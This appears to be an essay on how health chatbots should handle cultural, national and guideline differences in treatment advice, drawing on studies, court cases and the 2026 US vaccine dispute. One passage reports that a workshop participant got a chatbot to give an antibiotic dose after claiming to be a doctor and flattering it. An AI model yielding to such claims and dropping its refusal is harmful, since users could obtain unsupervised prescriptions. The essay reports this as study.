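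One large model's score rose by ten percentage points when researchers added medically irrelevant cultural notes to the answers. This should worry anyone who wants a chatbot to adapt its treatment advice to a patient's culture, because a model relying on the cultural cue instead of medical information can recommend the wrong plant to a sick person.

In *TreeProbe*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a similar test for Tibetan medicine, which explains disease as an imbalance of three humours. Its 4,719 questions draw on the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's foundational text. Each multiple-choice question has one correct Tibetan answer and three wrong ones, taken from Tibetan medicine, traditional Chinese medicine and Western medicine. When given no example to follow, the best of six models, Qwen3.5, averaged 60.55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 40.61%.

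Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' errors drift systematically towards outside medical systems, but their main measure is weak evidence for this. Two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picked wrong options at random would choose two outside options for every Tibetan one. The models' ratios ranged from roughly 1.6 to 2.5, which includes the ratio of 2 expected by chance.

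A follow-up test is more persuasive. The researchers reused treatment questions that each model had answered correctly, this time offering three treatments that experts judged comparable, one from each system. The questions still made the Tibetan setting clear. Four models kept the Tibetan answer in 72–85% of cases, but DeepSeek-V3.2 kept it in only half. When the researchers replaced the Chinese treatment with a wrong one, DeepSeek chose it in 40.5% of cases and the correct Tibetan treatment in 24%.

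TreeProbe measures how faithfully a model reproduces Tibetan medicine, but it doesn't measure whether the treatments work. A student of Tibetan medicine who asks what the *Four Tantras* recommends should get an accurate answer, but a model could score 100% on TreeProbe and still be unable to answer a patient who asks what will cure her.

Peters and colleagues held eight day-long workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain, and analysed all but an 11-person pilot. The researchers say half of the workshops were for laypeople and half for professionals. Participants made up stories about line drawings of people discussing health, then talked to a chatbot that played a character from their story.

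In many of the stories, health decisions were a family matter. A layperson in Lima said that clinics turn away older patients who arrive without their children. Others mentioned herbs and a healing practice in which someone passes an egg over the patient. Money, distance and empty pharmacies also came up often. The researchers conclude that a chatbot has to take all of this into account. Their example is advice to buy an electric air filter for asthma, which is useless in a house with frequent power cuts and no glass in the windows.

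Participants wanted fairly conventional things from a chatbot: trustworthy, up-to-date information, directions to nearby services, and emotional support. Some insisted that it should not diagnose or prescribe at all. "That's what the doctor is for," said a professional in Córdoba. The workshops give good reasons to fit advice to people's lives, but little support for using local custom to judge which drug works.

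Professionals disagree about the wider question. Bui and colleagues asked 348 of them in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the approaches of the culture associated with each language. At least 75% of anthropologists in each country chose the second option, as did 35% of medical professionals in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. The survey offered only these two positions and a space for other answers, so its results don't separate respondents who wanted a different treatment from those who wanted only a different explanation. It also did not include patients as a group.

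### Untested remedies and useless ones

People who defend traditional medicine often point out that a lack of evidence for a remedy is not evidence that it fails. Trials are expensive, and companies have little reason to pay for one on a plant they can't patent. Some traditional remedies have turned out to work very well. In the 1970s Chinese researchers looking for malaria drugs tested sweet wormwood, which an ancient Chinese text recommended for fevers, and extracted artemisinin from it. Drugs derived from artemisinin are now the standard treatment for malaria.

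This defence does not apply to antibiotics for colds. Researchers have tested them in many trials and found that they do not shorten the illness. The drugs also came from modern laboratories, and doctors taught patients to expect them, so their use for colds is not a neglected tradition. A chatbot that tells the man in Bangalore not to take them is correcting a local misuse of Western medicine rather than imposing Western medicine on a local system of healing.

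An adviser should say that nobody knows whether an untested remedy works, and then consider how it might harm the patient. Long use is some evidence of safety, because people would notice if a plant killed within hours, but they are much less likely to notice harm that takes years. Healers in several countries used birthwort (*Aristolochia*) for centuries before researchers established that it causes kidney failure and cancer.

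Whether an adviser should object to a local remedy also depends on the alternatives. If someone drinks ginger tea for a cold, there is little reason to object, since no drug would cure the cold. But malaria has effective drugs. Nimo and colleagues illustrate good cultural adaptation with a chatbot that mentions bitter leaf, a common local remedy, when a user in Nigeria asks about treating malaria. In a small trial published in 2009, an infusion of bitter leaf cleared the parasites from only a minority of patients, whereas artemisinin combinations normally cure more than nine in ten. A chatbot can mention bitter leaf, but it should make clear that the patient also needs the drugs, and quickly. Nimo and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of equal effectiveness may not hold in every case.

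### Refusing a treatment and demanding one

Autonomy gives patients a much stronger claim to refuse treatment than to demand it. The leading English case is *Burke v General Medical Council* (2005). Leslie Burke had a degenerative brain disease that would eventually leave him unable to swallow, and he feared that doctors would stop tube-feeding him when he wanted it to continue. The High Court ruled largely in his favour, but the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. It held that a patient may refuse any treatment but cannot oblige a doctor to provide one that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate, although the doctor should offer to arrange a second opinion.

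The court said that doctors had to keep feeding a competent patient who, like Burke, wanted to live, but that this obligation came from their duty to care for him and not simply from his demand.

The reason for the distinction is that a refusal only requires others to leave the patient alone, while a demand requires a doctor to do something she believes is useless or harmful. By this reasoning, the woman with headaches may refuse tablets, but she has no right to make a doctor inject her.

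The distinction applies to a chatbot even though it doesn't give injections or sign prescriptions, because a user can still demand that it recommend the treatment he prefers. Autonomy leaves the final choice to him and entitles him to honest information, including about options the adviser thinks are poor, but it doesn't entitle him to hear that antibiotics will cure his cold. False information would make his choice less free, since he would be choosing a cure he won't get.

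When users have already decided on a treatment, the chatbot can respect their choice without endorsing it. Suppose the man with the cold has bought azithromycin and asks whether he can take it with his heart medicine. The chatbot should tell him that the antibiotic won't help, but it should also answer his question, because azithromycin can disturb the heart's rhythm and some heart drugs increase that danger. If the woman is going to have her injection anyway, the chatbot can tell her to insist on a new needle from a sealed packet.

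The difference between advising and prescribing is also smaller where pharmacies sell antibiotics without a prescription. If a chatbot names a drug and a dose, the user can buy it minutes later without seeing a doctor. In the workshops that Peters and colleagues ran, a professional in Córdoba easily got past the chatbot's refusal to prescribe. It named an antibiotic after he said he was a doctor, and after some flattery it gave him the daily dose of ciprofloxacin for a urinary infection. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, an old model, but any chatbot has difficulty checking who is asking.

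### Whether custom reflects what people want

The community version of the view assumes that local custom reflects what local people want. The trial by Wagner and colleagues gives strong reason to doubt this, because it compared providers' beliefs about their patients with what people said they wanted.

The researchers worked with private providers in 2022. They chose Karnataka and Bihar because the states differ so much, according to LoJacono (2024) in *Research*. Karnataka has above-average income and ORS use, while Bihar is one of India's poorest states and has below-average ORS use. Actors made about 2,000 unannounced visits, posing as fathers with a sick two-year-old at home. To state a preference, the actors showed the provider a photo of an ORS packet or of antibiotics.

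Asking for oral rehydration salts (ORS) raised the share of providers who gave them by 27 percentage points. Giving providers free ORS raised that share by only 7 points on average, though by 17 at clinics that sell medicines themselves. Profit had little effect overall, even though antibiotics earned providers nearly twice as much as ORS.

Wagner and colleagues found that providers' mistaken belief that few patients wanted ORS explained far more of the failure to prescribe it than lack of stock or profit did. In household surveys, people preferred ORS more often than any other treatment.

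A health AI that took its standard from what clinics usually do would therefore have copied the providers' mistake and steered parents away from a treatment that many of them wanted, in the name of respecting their culture. The same trial suggests that a chatbot would be more useful if it told parents when their child needs ORS, because parents who ask for it at the clinic are probably much more likely to get it.

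Other surveys make parents' preferences look less clear. Zwisler, Simpson and Moodley (2013), in *Treatment of diarrhea in young children*, report that 62% of 404 Indian caregivers ranked antibiotics as the strongest medicine for diarrhoea and only 23% ranked ORS first, though caregivers generally thought well of ORS. These results may be compatible with the trial's, since a parent can think antibiotics are stronger and still prefer something gentler for a toddler. The surveys also took place ten years apart. In Bangladesh, *Maternal perception, barriers, and facilitators regarding oral rehydration salt solution* describes caregivers who often consider ORS ineffective because it does not stop the watery stools. Some parents do want the customary drug, but prescriptions alone don't show how many.

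Even an accurate survey would not show who should speak for a community. In the Latin American workshops, a woman in Huancayo described husbands and in-laws who don't let women go to the doctor. Another participant said older relatives see no need for women to go to a clinic to give birth, because they were all born at home. If a pregnant woman asks a chatbot whether to go to a clinic, following her community's standard could mean siding with her in-laws against her. Respect for her autonomy supports giving her the information she asked for, and perhaps helping her explain it to them.

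Kleinman himself later warned against treating patients as examples of their culture. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, recommend that doctors ask each patient what she calls the problem, what she thinks caused it and what she fears most about the treatment, rather than ask what Mexicans, for example, call the problem. They concede that researchers have not shown that systematic attention to culture improves care.

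One of their cases involved a Mexican man in California whose four-year-old son had HIV and kept missing appointments. The clinicians assumed the father had a very different cultural understanding of the disease. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely. He drove a bus for very low pay, often on late shifts, and had no time to bring his son in as often as the doctors asked.

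## The view that each country's medical authorities should set the standard

A health AI could follow the bodies responsible for medical standards in each country, such as a health ministry or a national guideline panel. It would then give French users the French recommendation and Kenyan users the Kenyan one. The AI would rely on these bodies rather than on local prescribing habits, which are a poor guide to what a community wants, or on a patient's relatives, who may not represent her wishes.

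This view also calls for content adaptation, but the recommended treatment depends on a country's official review of the evidence instead of its customs. It makes almost no difference to the three Bangalore patients, because Indian guidelines also reject antibiotics for colds and recommend ORS and zinc for diarrhoea. It matters when competent national bodies make different recommendations for the same condition.

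### What national bodies know

Some facts doctors need are local. In 2016 a strain of typhoid that resists ceftriaxone, a standard treatment in much of the world, began to spread in Pakistan. Doctors there now rely on azithromycin or on carbapenems, a more expensive group of injected antibiotics. If a chatbot followed a foreign guideline and recommended ceftriaxone for typhoid in Karachi, the drug would often fail.

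Supply and law also vary by country. German doctors often prescribe the painkiller metamizole, but regulators in the United States and Britain keep it off the market because in rare cases it destroys the white blood cells that fight infection. Recommending it to someone in Ohio would therefore be no use to them.

National bodies can also gather information that an AI company usually lacks. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S* describes how the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the CDC, worked before 2025. For a year or two before regulators licensed a vaccine, the committee studied who caught the disease, how safe and effective the vaccine was, and what doctors and the public thought of it. It used data from sources including state health departments,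 insurers, universities and manufacturers.

Another argument for this view is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a government that runs its health service badly, and courts can overturn an agency's unlawful decisions. But if a company in California picks one medical standard for the whole world, Kenyans can hold it accountable only as customers.

These checks are weak in countries without free elections or independent courts. Many poorer countries also can't afford to write guidelines for most illnesses, and rely heavily on the WHO's. Circumstances can also differ a lot within one country. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *It's still 100% on me* that American doctors must sometimes follow a guideline their own hospital has written for local circumstances instead of a specialist society's.

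### How a country adapts a guideline

A national panel rarely has to write guidelines from scratch. More than a hundred organisations use GRADE, a system for rating evidence and moving from it to a recommendation. In 2017 Holger Schünemann and colleagues published GRADE-ADOLOPMENT (from adoption, adaptation and development), a version for panels that want to reuse existing guidelines. They had developed it partly with Saudi Arabia's health ministry.

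A panel first chooses the questions that matter in its country and looks for trustworthy guidelines that already answer them. It reuses their evidence summaries, updates them with newer trials, and adds local data on how common the disease is and what treatment costs. The members then work through a table of criteria, judging how serious the problem is, how large and how certain the benefits and harms are, and how much patients care about each outcome. They also consider cost, fairness, whether people would accept the treatment and whether clinics could provide it. Then they adopt the original recommendation, adapt it or write a new one. If they change it, anyone can see from the table which judgement led to the change.

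Custom has a small role in this method, because a panel can decide against a treatment that hardly anyone would take. But a treatment must also have benefits, so a panel would not recommend antibiotics for colds just because they are popular.

Two panels can follow the method correctly, agree about every trial and still reach different recommendations. Trials usually report the proportion by which a treatment reduces a risk, and this proportion is often similar in different countries. The number of people it helps also depends on how common the disease is:

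cases prevented per 1,000 people = cases expected per 1,000 people × proportion prevented

Suppose a vaccine prevents half of all cases of a disease and seriously harms one person in 1,000. In a country where 20 people in 1,000 would catch the disease, the vaccine prevents ten cases for every person it harms. In a country where only one person in 1,000 would catch it, the vaccine prevents one case for every two people it harms. If the disease and the harm are equally bad, a panel should recommend the vaccine in the first country and reject it in the second.

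For example, Indian hospitals give newborns the tuberculosis vaccine, BCG, because tuberculosis is common in India and the vaccine protects young children from its deadliest forms. American doctors don't give it routinely, since few American babies ever encounter tuberculosis and BCG can cause false positives on the skin test for it. A chatbot should give different answers to parents in Delhi and Denver, and neither family would get worse care as a result.

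### The standard of care in negligence law

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence has to show that the care fell below some standard, and courts have argued for well over a century about whether that standard should be local or national. In the 19th century, American courts adopted the locality rule, which compared a doctor only with others in the same or a similar place. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a small-town doctor who had operated on a badly cut wrist needed only the skill of ordinary doctors in similar localities. The rule was reasonable when country doctors had few colleagues, journals or hospitals. But it also let doctors defend poor care by showing that it was normal locally, and patients struggled to find a local doctor who would testify against a neighbour.

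The same court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist in New Bedford had given a woman 8 milligrams of a spinal anaesthetic during childbirth, and she later complained of numbness and weakness in her leg. That dose was customary in New Bedford, but there was evidence that good practice called for 5 milligrams or less, the usual dose in Boston, some 50 miles away. The trial judge told the jury to apply the New Bedford standard, and the anaesthetist won. The higher court ordered a new trial and held that a specialist must show the skill of the average qualified specialist, although a jury may consider the resources he had.

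Most states have since dropped the strict rule, though Tennessee and Idaho still compare doctors with others in their own or a similar community.

English courts relied instead on professional opinion. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The Supreme Court of India endorsed this test in *Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab* (2005).

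In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords limited the protection that *Bolam* seems to give any custom that enough doctors share. It held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, although it expected this to be rare. Experts must have weighed the risks and benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. An Indian doctor who gives antibiotics for a cold could easily find colleagues who do the same, but they would have trouble explaining how the drug helps.

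The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Its restatement on medical malpractice, approved in 2024, defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent in similar circumstances. Many states had previously defined it by what doctors customarily do. Under the restatement, custom is still evidence of competent care, but a jury may decide that a common practice is not good enough. Mansi and colleagues point out that American courts also accept professional societies' guidelines as evidence.

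American and English law have become less willing to treat common practice as a complete defence, though both still allow for circumstances. This gives some support to national standards over local habits. However, negligence law sets the minimum a doctor must meet to avoid paying damages, and a chatbot should aim higher. The rule on informing patients may also be more relevant to a chatbot than the rules on treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if doctors do not customarily mention them.

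### Whether models follow national guidelines

A model can follow a country's guidelines only if it has learned them. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about which scan to order. The paper uses stroke to show why such guidelines differ. Clots cause most strokes and bleeding causes the rest, and a drug that dissolves clots can kill a patient who is bleeding. American protocols start with a CT scan, which rules out bleeding quickly, while French ones favour early MRI, which shows more about the cause and the likely outcome. Each choice fits how the country's hospitals organise emergency care, so a chatbot that recommends the other country's scan may delay treatment even though both scans are good.

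The researchers wrote 30 fictional cases in which an American professional society disagreed with one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole. When they presented the cases in English without naming a guideline, GPT-o3, Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 each followed the American guideline in 27 of the 30. In French, the models did so in 24 to 26. Mistral is a French company and DeepSeek a Chinese one, so the choices of American developers can't fully explain this.

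These answers are not clearly mistakes, because the researchers had not specified a guideline in the question, and a French prompt gives no reason to follow a British or Canadian one. The models' results were harder to excuse when the researchers did specify a guideline. The table shows how often each model then gave that guideline's recommendation.

| Model | US guideline, name only | Non-US guideline, name only | Non-US guideline, with web search | Non-US guideline, with full text |
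|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 87% | 30% | 50% | 87% |
| GPT-o3 | 77% | 37% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 30% | 63% | 80% |

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the web-search and full-text tests on the companies' public websites and the others through a programming interface. Still, the improvement is large, which suggests that the models could follow foreign guidelines but had not learned them well. Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the predominance of English and American sources in training data, although developers keep the details of that data secret. Specialized medical training did not solve the problem for MedGemma, a small medical model from Google, which followed a named non-US guideline in only one of 30 English cases.

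The three larger models date from spring 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still favour American advice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of Google's Gemini models on 731 pairs of cases, built from differences between the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors. The models were told which region applied. On average, they scored 11.1 percentage points higher on the American version. Web search raised their scores on the international version by 4.2 points. Supplying the right edition raised those scores by 18.9 points and cut the gap to 5.4, while supplying the wrong edition made the answers much worse.

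The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because the international edition is not any one country's guideline and a Gemini model marked the answers. Some answers mentioned NHS services or Britain's emergency number, 999, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. This kind of mistake is worrying because a British user would have little chance of noticing it in an answer that looks British.

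A deployer who wants a chatbot to follow national guidelines should therefore give it the text instead of relying on an instruction such as "follow French guidelines". The relevant passage may be enough. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' main tests, which used American guidance, every model did better with a short structured excerpt than with the whole document, which covers many kinds of patient and several lines of treatment.

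### National guidelines and what local doctors do

A country's standard could mean its published guidelines or what its doctors ordinarily do, and the two may differ widely. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, compared how 51 Kenyan clinicians and five language models answered requests for advice in which Kenyan nurses described patients. Six family physicians who practise in Kenya rated the answers to 507 of these requests without knowing who had written each answer. For alignment with medical guidelines and evidence, the clinicians averaged 2.86 out of 5, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72.

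The comparison favoured the models in several ways. The researchers asked the clinicians to reply as if advising a nurse, but told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians typically wrote about 100 words by hand, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words, giving them more room to be complete. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. The raters also often disagreed with one another, and they scored how well answers matched established guidelines in general, not Kenya's in particular.

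Mwaniki and colleagues suggest that some of the clinicians' low scores may reflect sensible decisions in clinics that lack drugs, money or time. For example, a rater may mark a doctor down for leaving out a blood test when the nearest laboratory is three hours away. But scarcity probably explains only part of the gap, because the raters knew Kenyan conditions and also scored how well each answer took account of local culture and resources. The clinicians did well on that measure, at 4.33, but the best model, o3, scored 4.86.

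Doctors elsewhere also miss parts of guidelines. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, the answers of nine board-certified primary care physicians fully matched the reference recommendations in 50.5% of 200 cases. However, more than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine.

If ordinary practice were the standard, a chatbot with access to the guideline would have to leave out advice that experienced Kenyan doctors considered important, which would defeat the purpose of asking it. Authorities write guidelines partly because practice falls short of what they want, so deferring to the authorities should mean following their guidelines. Local practice is still useful evidence of which tests and drugs a patient can get.

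### The American split over childhood vaccines

Deferring to a country's medical authorities is much harder when they disagree with each other, as they have in the United States. A federal judge's ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Murphy, 2026), traces the dispute to May 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. He did so without consulting ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In June he dismissed all 17 of the committee's members and began appointing new ones.

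On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children from 17 to 11, again without going through the committee. It now recommended others, including those against flu, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and rotavirus, only for children at high risk or after parents had discussed them with a doctor. Jim O'Neill, then the CDC's director, said he had relied on talks with American officials and with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark, and on a review of practice in similar countries.

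Three weeks later the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional association for American children's doctors, published its own fuller schedule. At least 28 state health departments said they would follow the AAP, according to *Pediatric group breaks with CDC's revised vaccine schedule* (Becker's Hospital Review). States had traditionally relied on the CDC, but *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026) reports that some began separating their recommendations from the federal ones in 2025 because they expected the CDC to make such changes.

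Doctors also had to worry about legal risk. When the Academy published an earlier schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned that recommendations that depart from the CDC's list "are not shielded from liability" under the Vaccine Injury Act, the 1986 law that compensates people injured by vaccines and limits lawsuits.

On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 new committee members and the votes they had taken. He found that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing the committee and by replacing its members without the usual screening. He ruled on procedure, but he also saw bypassing the committee as a sign of "an abandonment of the technical knowledge and expertise" it held. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026) reports that the ruling gave some relief to doctors who feared lawsuits for following the scientific consensus. Insurers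 had already promised to cover the earlier schedule until the end of 2026.

The government appealed on 29 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*. Writing for the government, Woodward and Zorn (2026) complained in their *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one district judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". The appeal judges also had doubts about the ruling, and one could not tell what authority it was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Meanwhile, a federal judge in California allowed a group of states to pursue a separate challenge, Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge To HHS Vax Overhaul* reports. The states argue that the cuts could raise their healthcare costs and force them to adjust their laws.

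President Trump has continued to push for a shorter childhood vaccine schedule. On 29 May he ordered the CDC to bring its schedule closer to those of similar countries, and on 10 August he signed another order that called for fewer vaccines and for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots. Mosbergen (2026) explains in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that such an order can direct federal agencies but can't itself change the schedule. In August the official schedule was still the one from mid-2025, with routine vaccines against 16 diseases.

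Researchers do not appear to have published a test of how chatbots answered parents' questions during these months. The closest evidence comes from Bergamaschi and colleagues, who also tested the Gemini models on 630 cases in which American guidance had recently changed. The models gave the current recommendation about 71% of the time and often gave the old one instead. Web search improved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while giving the models the revised text improved it by 15.

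The vaccine schedule poses a further problem because its newest version was not the valid one. A chatbot that found the January schedule in April would have had a genuine CDC document, but a court had suspended it and an older schedule was in force.

### What to do when official bodies disagree

A chatbot that followed whichever body has legal authority would have told parents in February 2026 that healthy children did not routinely need a flu vaccine, and in late March that they did, although nothing about flu or the vaccine had changed. A government or court can decide what schools require, what public insurance pays for and which drugs pharmacies may sell, but it can't settle how well a vaccine works. An official recommendation is good evidence of that only if the body that issued it used a reliable process.

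The case for national authorities depended on their local knowledge, their expert review and their accountability to the public. The January schedule did badly on the first two. The CDC bypassed the committee that reviews American evidence and gave other countries' schedules a large role. Denmark can forgo vaccinating every baby against hepatitis B partly because it tests nearly all pregnant women for the virus and treats the babies of those who carry it. The American health system misses more of the pregnant women who carry the virus, so copying the Danish schedule without the Danish system does not adapt the guideline to local conditions. CIDRAP rejects comparisons with "peer" countries as a basis for vaccine policy, and the Academy's president said in August that no new evidence justified significant changes.

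The government has a better argument on accountability. Americans elected the president who appointed Kennedy, whereas the Academy is a private association whose recommendations Kennedy has called "corporate-friendly". It is also fair to ask experts to review why some healthy, rich countries recommend fewer vaccines, but the CDC changed the schedule without a review from its own committee. Winning an election doesn't make a government's claims about disease more likely to be true, though it does give the government the right to decide what it will pay for, and perhaps how to weigh a small benefit against a small risk.

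In a more extreme case, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned around 2000 whether HIV causes AIDS. His government limited nevirapine, a drug that reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV, to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered it to remove the restrictions in 2002. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that delays in providing HIV drugs between 2000 and 2005 caused more than 330,000 deaths. A chatbot that deferred to the health ministry would have left out information that pregnant women with HIV needed.

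Following a national authority is therefore a sensible default, but it needs exceptions. To decide when to make one, a developer can check whether the authority published its evidence, consulted its own experts and explained what had changed, and whether competent bodies in countries with similar conditions agree. India's BCG policy meets these criteria even though it differs from America's, while the January schedule fails most of them.

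Letting an AI company judge governments this way is risky. The company may be wrong, or have commercial reasons to please one side. Its models also already lean towards American guidelines, so they might treat an unfamiliar recommendation as a bad one. The company should therefore depart from a national guideline only when there is strong public evidence against it, such as open objections from the country's own medical societies, and the chatbot should always tell the user what the official advice is.

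Suppose a mother in Ohio had asked a chatbot in February 2026 whether her healthy ten-week-old needed the rotavirus vaccine. If the chatbot had only listed the two positions and left the decision to her, she might have waited for the dispute to end. But babies have to start this vaccine before they are 15 weeks old, so by the court's ruling in March her child would have been too old or nearly so. A good answer would have told her that the Academy recommended the vaccine for all babies, that the CDC had just stopped doing so without new evidence against it, and that the vaccine prevents most severe rotavirus diarrhoea but very rarely causes a bowel blockage. It would then have recommended the vaccine, given her the deadline, and suggested that she ask her doctor about the cost.

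## The view that the treatment should stay fixed and the explanation should change

The good answer to the mother in Ohio included a firm recommendation and the reason she might hear a different one elsewhere. A health AI could handle local custom the same way, by recommending the guideline treatment to everyone but adapting the explanation to what each user probably expects.

Its main tool is the contextual explanation, a sentence that names the treatment the user probably expects and gives the reason for recommending another. Suppose the man of 35 describes his cold to a chatbot. A bare guideline answer might read:

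> You have a cold. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and take paracetamol if your temperature goes above 100°F.

The customary answer would be:

> You have a cold. Take an antibiotic once a day for five days, rest, and drink plenty of fluids.

With a contextual explanation, the guideline answer becomes:

> You have a cold. You may be expecting an antibiotic, because many doctors give one for this. But viruses cause colds and antibiotics only work on bacteria, so an antibiotic wouldn't make you better any sooner, and it might upset your stomach. Rest, drink plenty of fluids, and take paracetamol if your temperature goes above 100°F.

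The man's doctor has given him antibiotics for every cold, and he has always recovered. If a chatbot gives him the bare answer and tells him to rest, he can't tell whether it rejected antibiotics for a reason or lacks information about what doctors do. The explained answer recommends the same treatment but settles that question.

### The LEARN model

*A Teaching Framework for Cross-cultural Health Care* (Berlin and Fowkes, 1983) describes a similar method for clinicians whose patients may not share their beliefs about health. It is called the LEARN model, named for its five steps. The clinician listens to the patient's account of the problem, explains her own, acknowledges where the two agree and differ, recommends a treatment, and negotiates a plan that the patient will accept.

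The method builds on earlier work on drawing out patients' explanatory models. Berlin and Fowkes put more weight on giving doctors a way to find out what each patient thinks than on teaching them facts about particular cultures.

Ohio State University's *The LEARN Communication Model* advises the doctor to connect her explanation to something the patient already knows. To check his understanding, she should give him a small problem to solve with the new information rather than ask whether he understands. She should include his suggestions in the plan where she can. If one of them would do harm, she should explain the consequences and try to make the better plan more attractive. For the man with the cold, the plan might therefore include ginger tea but not azithromycin.

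Berlin and Fowkes reported that clinicians who used LEARN communicated better and that patients accepted their treatment plans more readily, but they were evaluating their own teaching method. There is little later evidence. *Health workforce cultural competency interventions*, a review of training programmes, found only two studies that used both LEARN and Kleinman's explanatory models, and called for research that directly compares different kinds of training.

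Some doctors' experience supports the general idea. In *Danish GPs’ Experiences When Managing Patients Presenting to General Practice*, seven family doctors said that patients with chest infections usually understood a decision not to prescribe antibiotics once they had heard the reasons. But one admitted that it is sometimes easier "to just give them something" than to argue. A chatbot doesn't keep other patients waiting while it explains, so it has less reason to give in.

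A single contextual explanation is a much reduced form of LEARN, because the chatbot guesses what the user expects instead of listening first. If the man had never thought of antibiotics, he would learn from the explanation that many doctors prescribe them for colds. Doctors at the Swedish clinics in *Interacting factors associated with Low antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* instead began with open questions about what the patient hoped for, and mentioned antibiotics only after deciding that the patient needed them. These clinics prescribed few antibiotics, even though they saw more patients who expected antibiotics than other clinics did.

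A chatbot that misses what the user means can also give an accurate answer to the wrong question. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 13 young women in Lahore a menstrual health chatbot for two weeks. Many Pakistanis class foods and medicines as warm or cool by their supposed effect on the body, not their temperature. One woman asked whether her dental medicine had made her bleed more because it was "warm". The chatbot took the word literally, told her that medicines are not warm, and went back to discussing the side effects of drugs. It could have replied that some medicines do increase bleeding, depending on how they affect clotting, and asked which one she had taken.

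The same chatbot did better when a user told it what people around her believed and it didn't have to guess. After it recommended sanitary pads, she objected that most people say pads cause infection. It replied that pads are safe if she changes them regularly, and that poor hygiene causes infection with both pads and cloth.

### What people in Bangalore preferred

Raghunath and colleagues tested contextual explanations in July 2024 on a large campus in Bangalore, whose staff include researchers, engineers, drivers, cooks and security guards. They recruited 200 adults in person, 100 for each of two phases. Participants saw WhatsApp screenshots of two chatbots talking first to the man with the cold, then to the toddler's parent and the woman with headaches in varying order. The chatbots asked similar questions and made the same diagnosis but recommended different treatments. If participants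 weren't comfortable reading, a researcher read the conversations aloud in English, Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. Participants then said which chatbot's advice they would accept, and why.

In phase 1, one chatbot gave the bare guideline treatment and the other gave the customary one. Raghunath and colleagues counted participants as preferring a chatbot if they chose it for at least two of the three illnesses. By this measure, 54 of the 100 participants preferred the customary chatbot. This result is indistinguishable from chance, although the paper's abstract describes it as a majority rejecting guideline advice. If all the participants had chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred nearly half the time.

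Although the overall split was nearly even, preferences differed greatly by education. Among participants with a university degree, 64% preferred the guideline chatbot, compared with 28% of those who had finished their education at or before grade 12. Each figure differs significantly from an even split. The overall result therefore depends heavily on whom the researchers recruited. Half of the participants were graduates, but if only a fifth had been, the same rates would have meant that about 65% preferred the customary chatbot. Sex, parenthood and recent experience of the illness made no significant difference.

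Many participants thought a medical consultation should end in a treatment, and they did not consider rest a treatment. "We can take rest by ourselves," said one, who asked why he would take time off work to hear that. Another said a chatbot that began by telling him he needed no medicine "seems like a scam". Participants also had great faith in the customary drugs. One described antibiotics as "effective for almost anything", and another believed they strengthen the immune system even when the illness is viral. Only two of the 100 participants said they chose the guideline chatbot because antibiotics are wrong for viral infections.

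The choice of treatment also affected how people judged the rest of the conversation. Participants called the customary chatbot smarter, more human and more empathetic, although the two chatbots differed little except in the treatment they recommended. One participant knew that zinc is used for diarrhoea but accepted the customary chatbot's advice because it "seems smarter".

In phase 2, another 100 people compared the customary chatbot with one that gave the guideline treatment and a contextual explanation. This time 85% preferred the guideline chatbot. The share who chose it for all three illnesses rose from 11% in phase 1 to 43%, while the share who chose the customary chatbot all three times fell from 23% to 2%.

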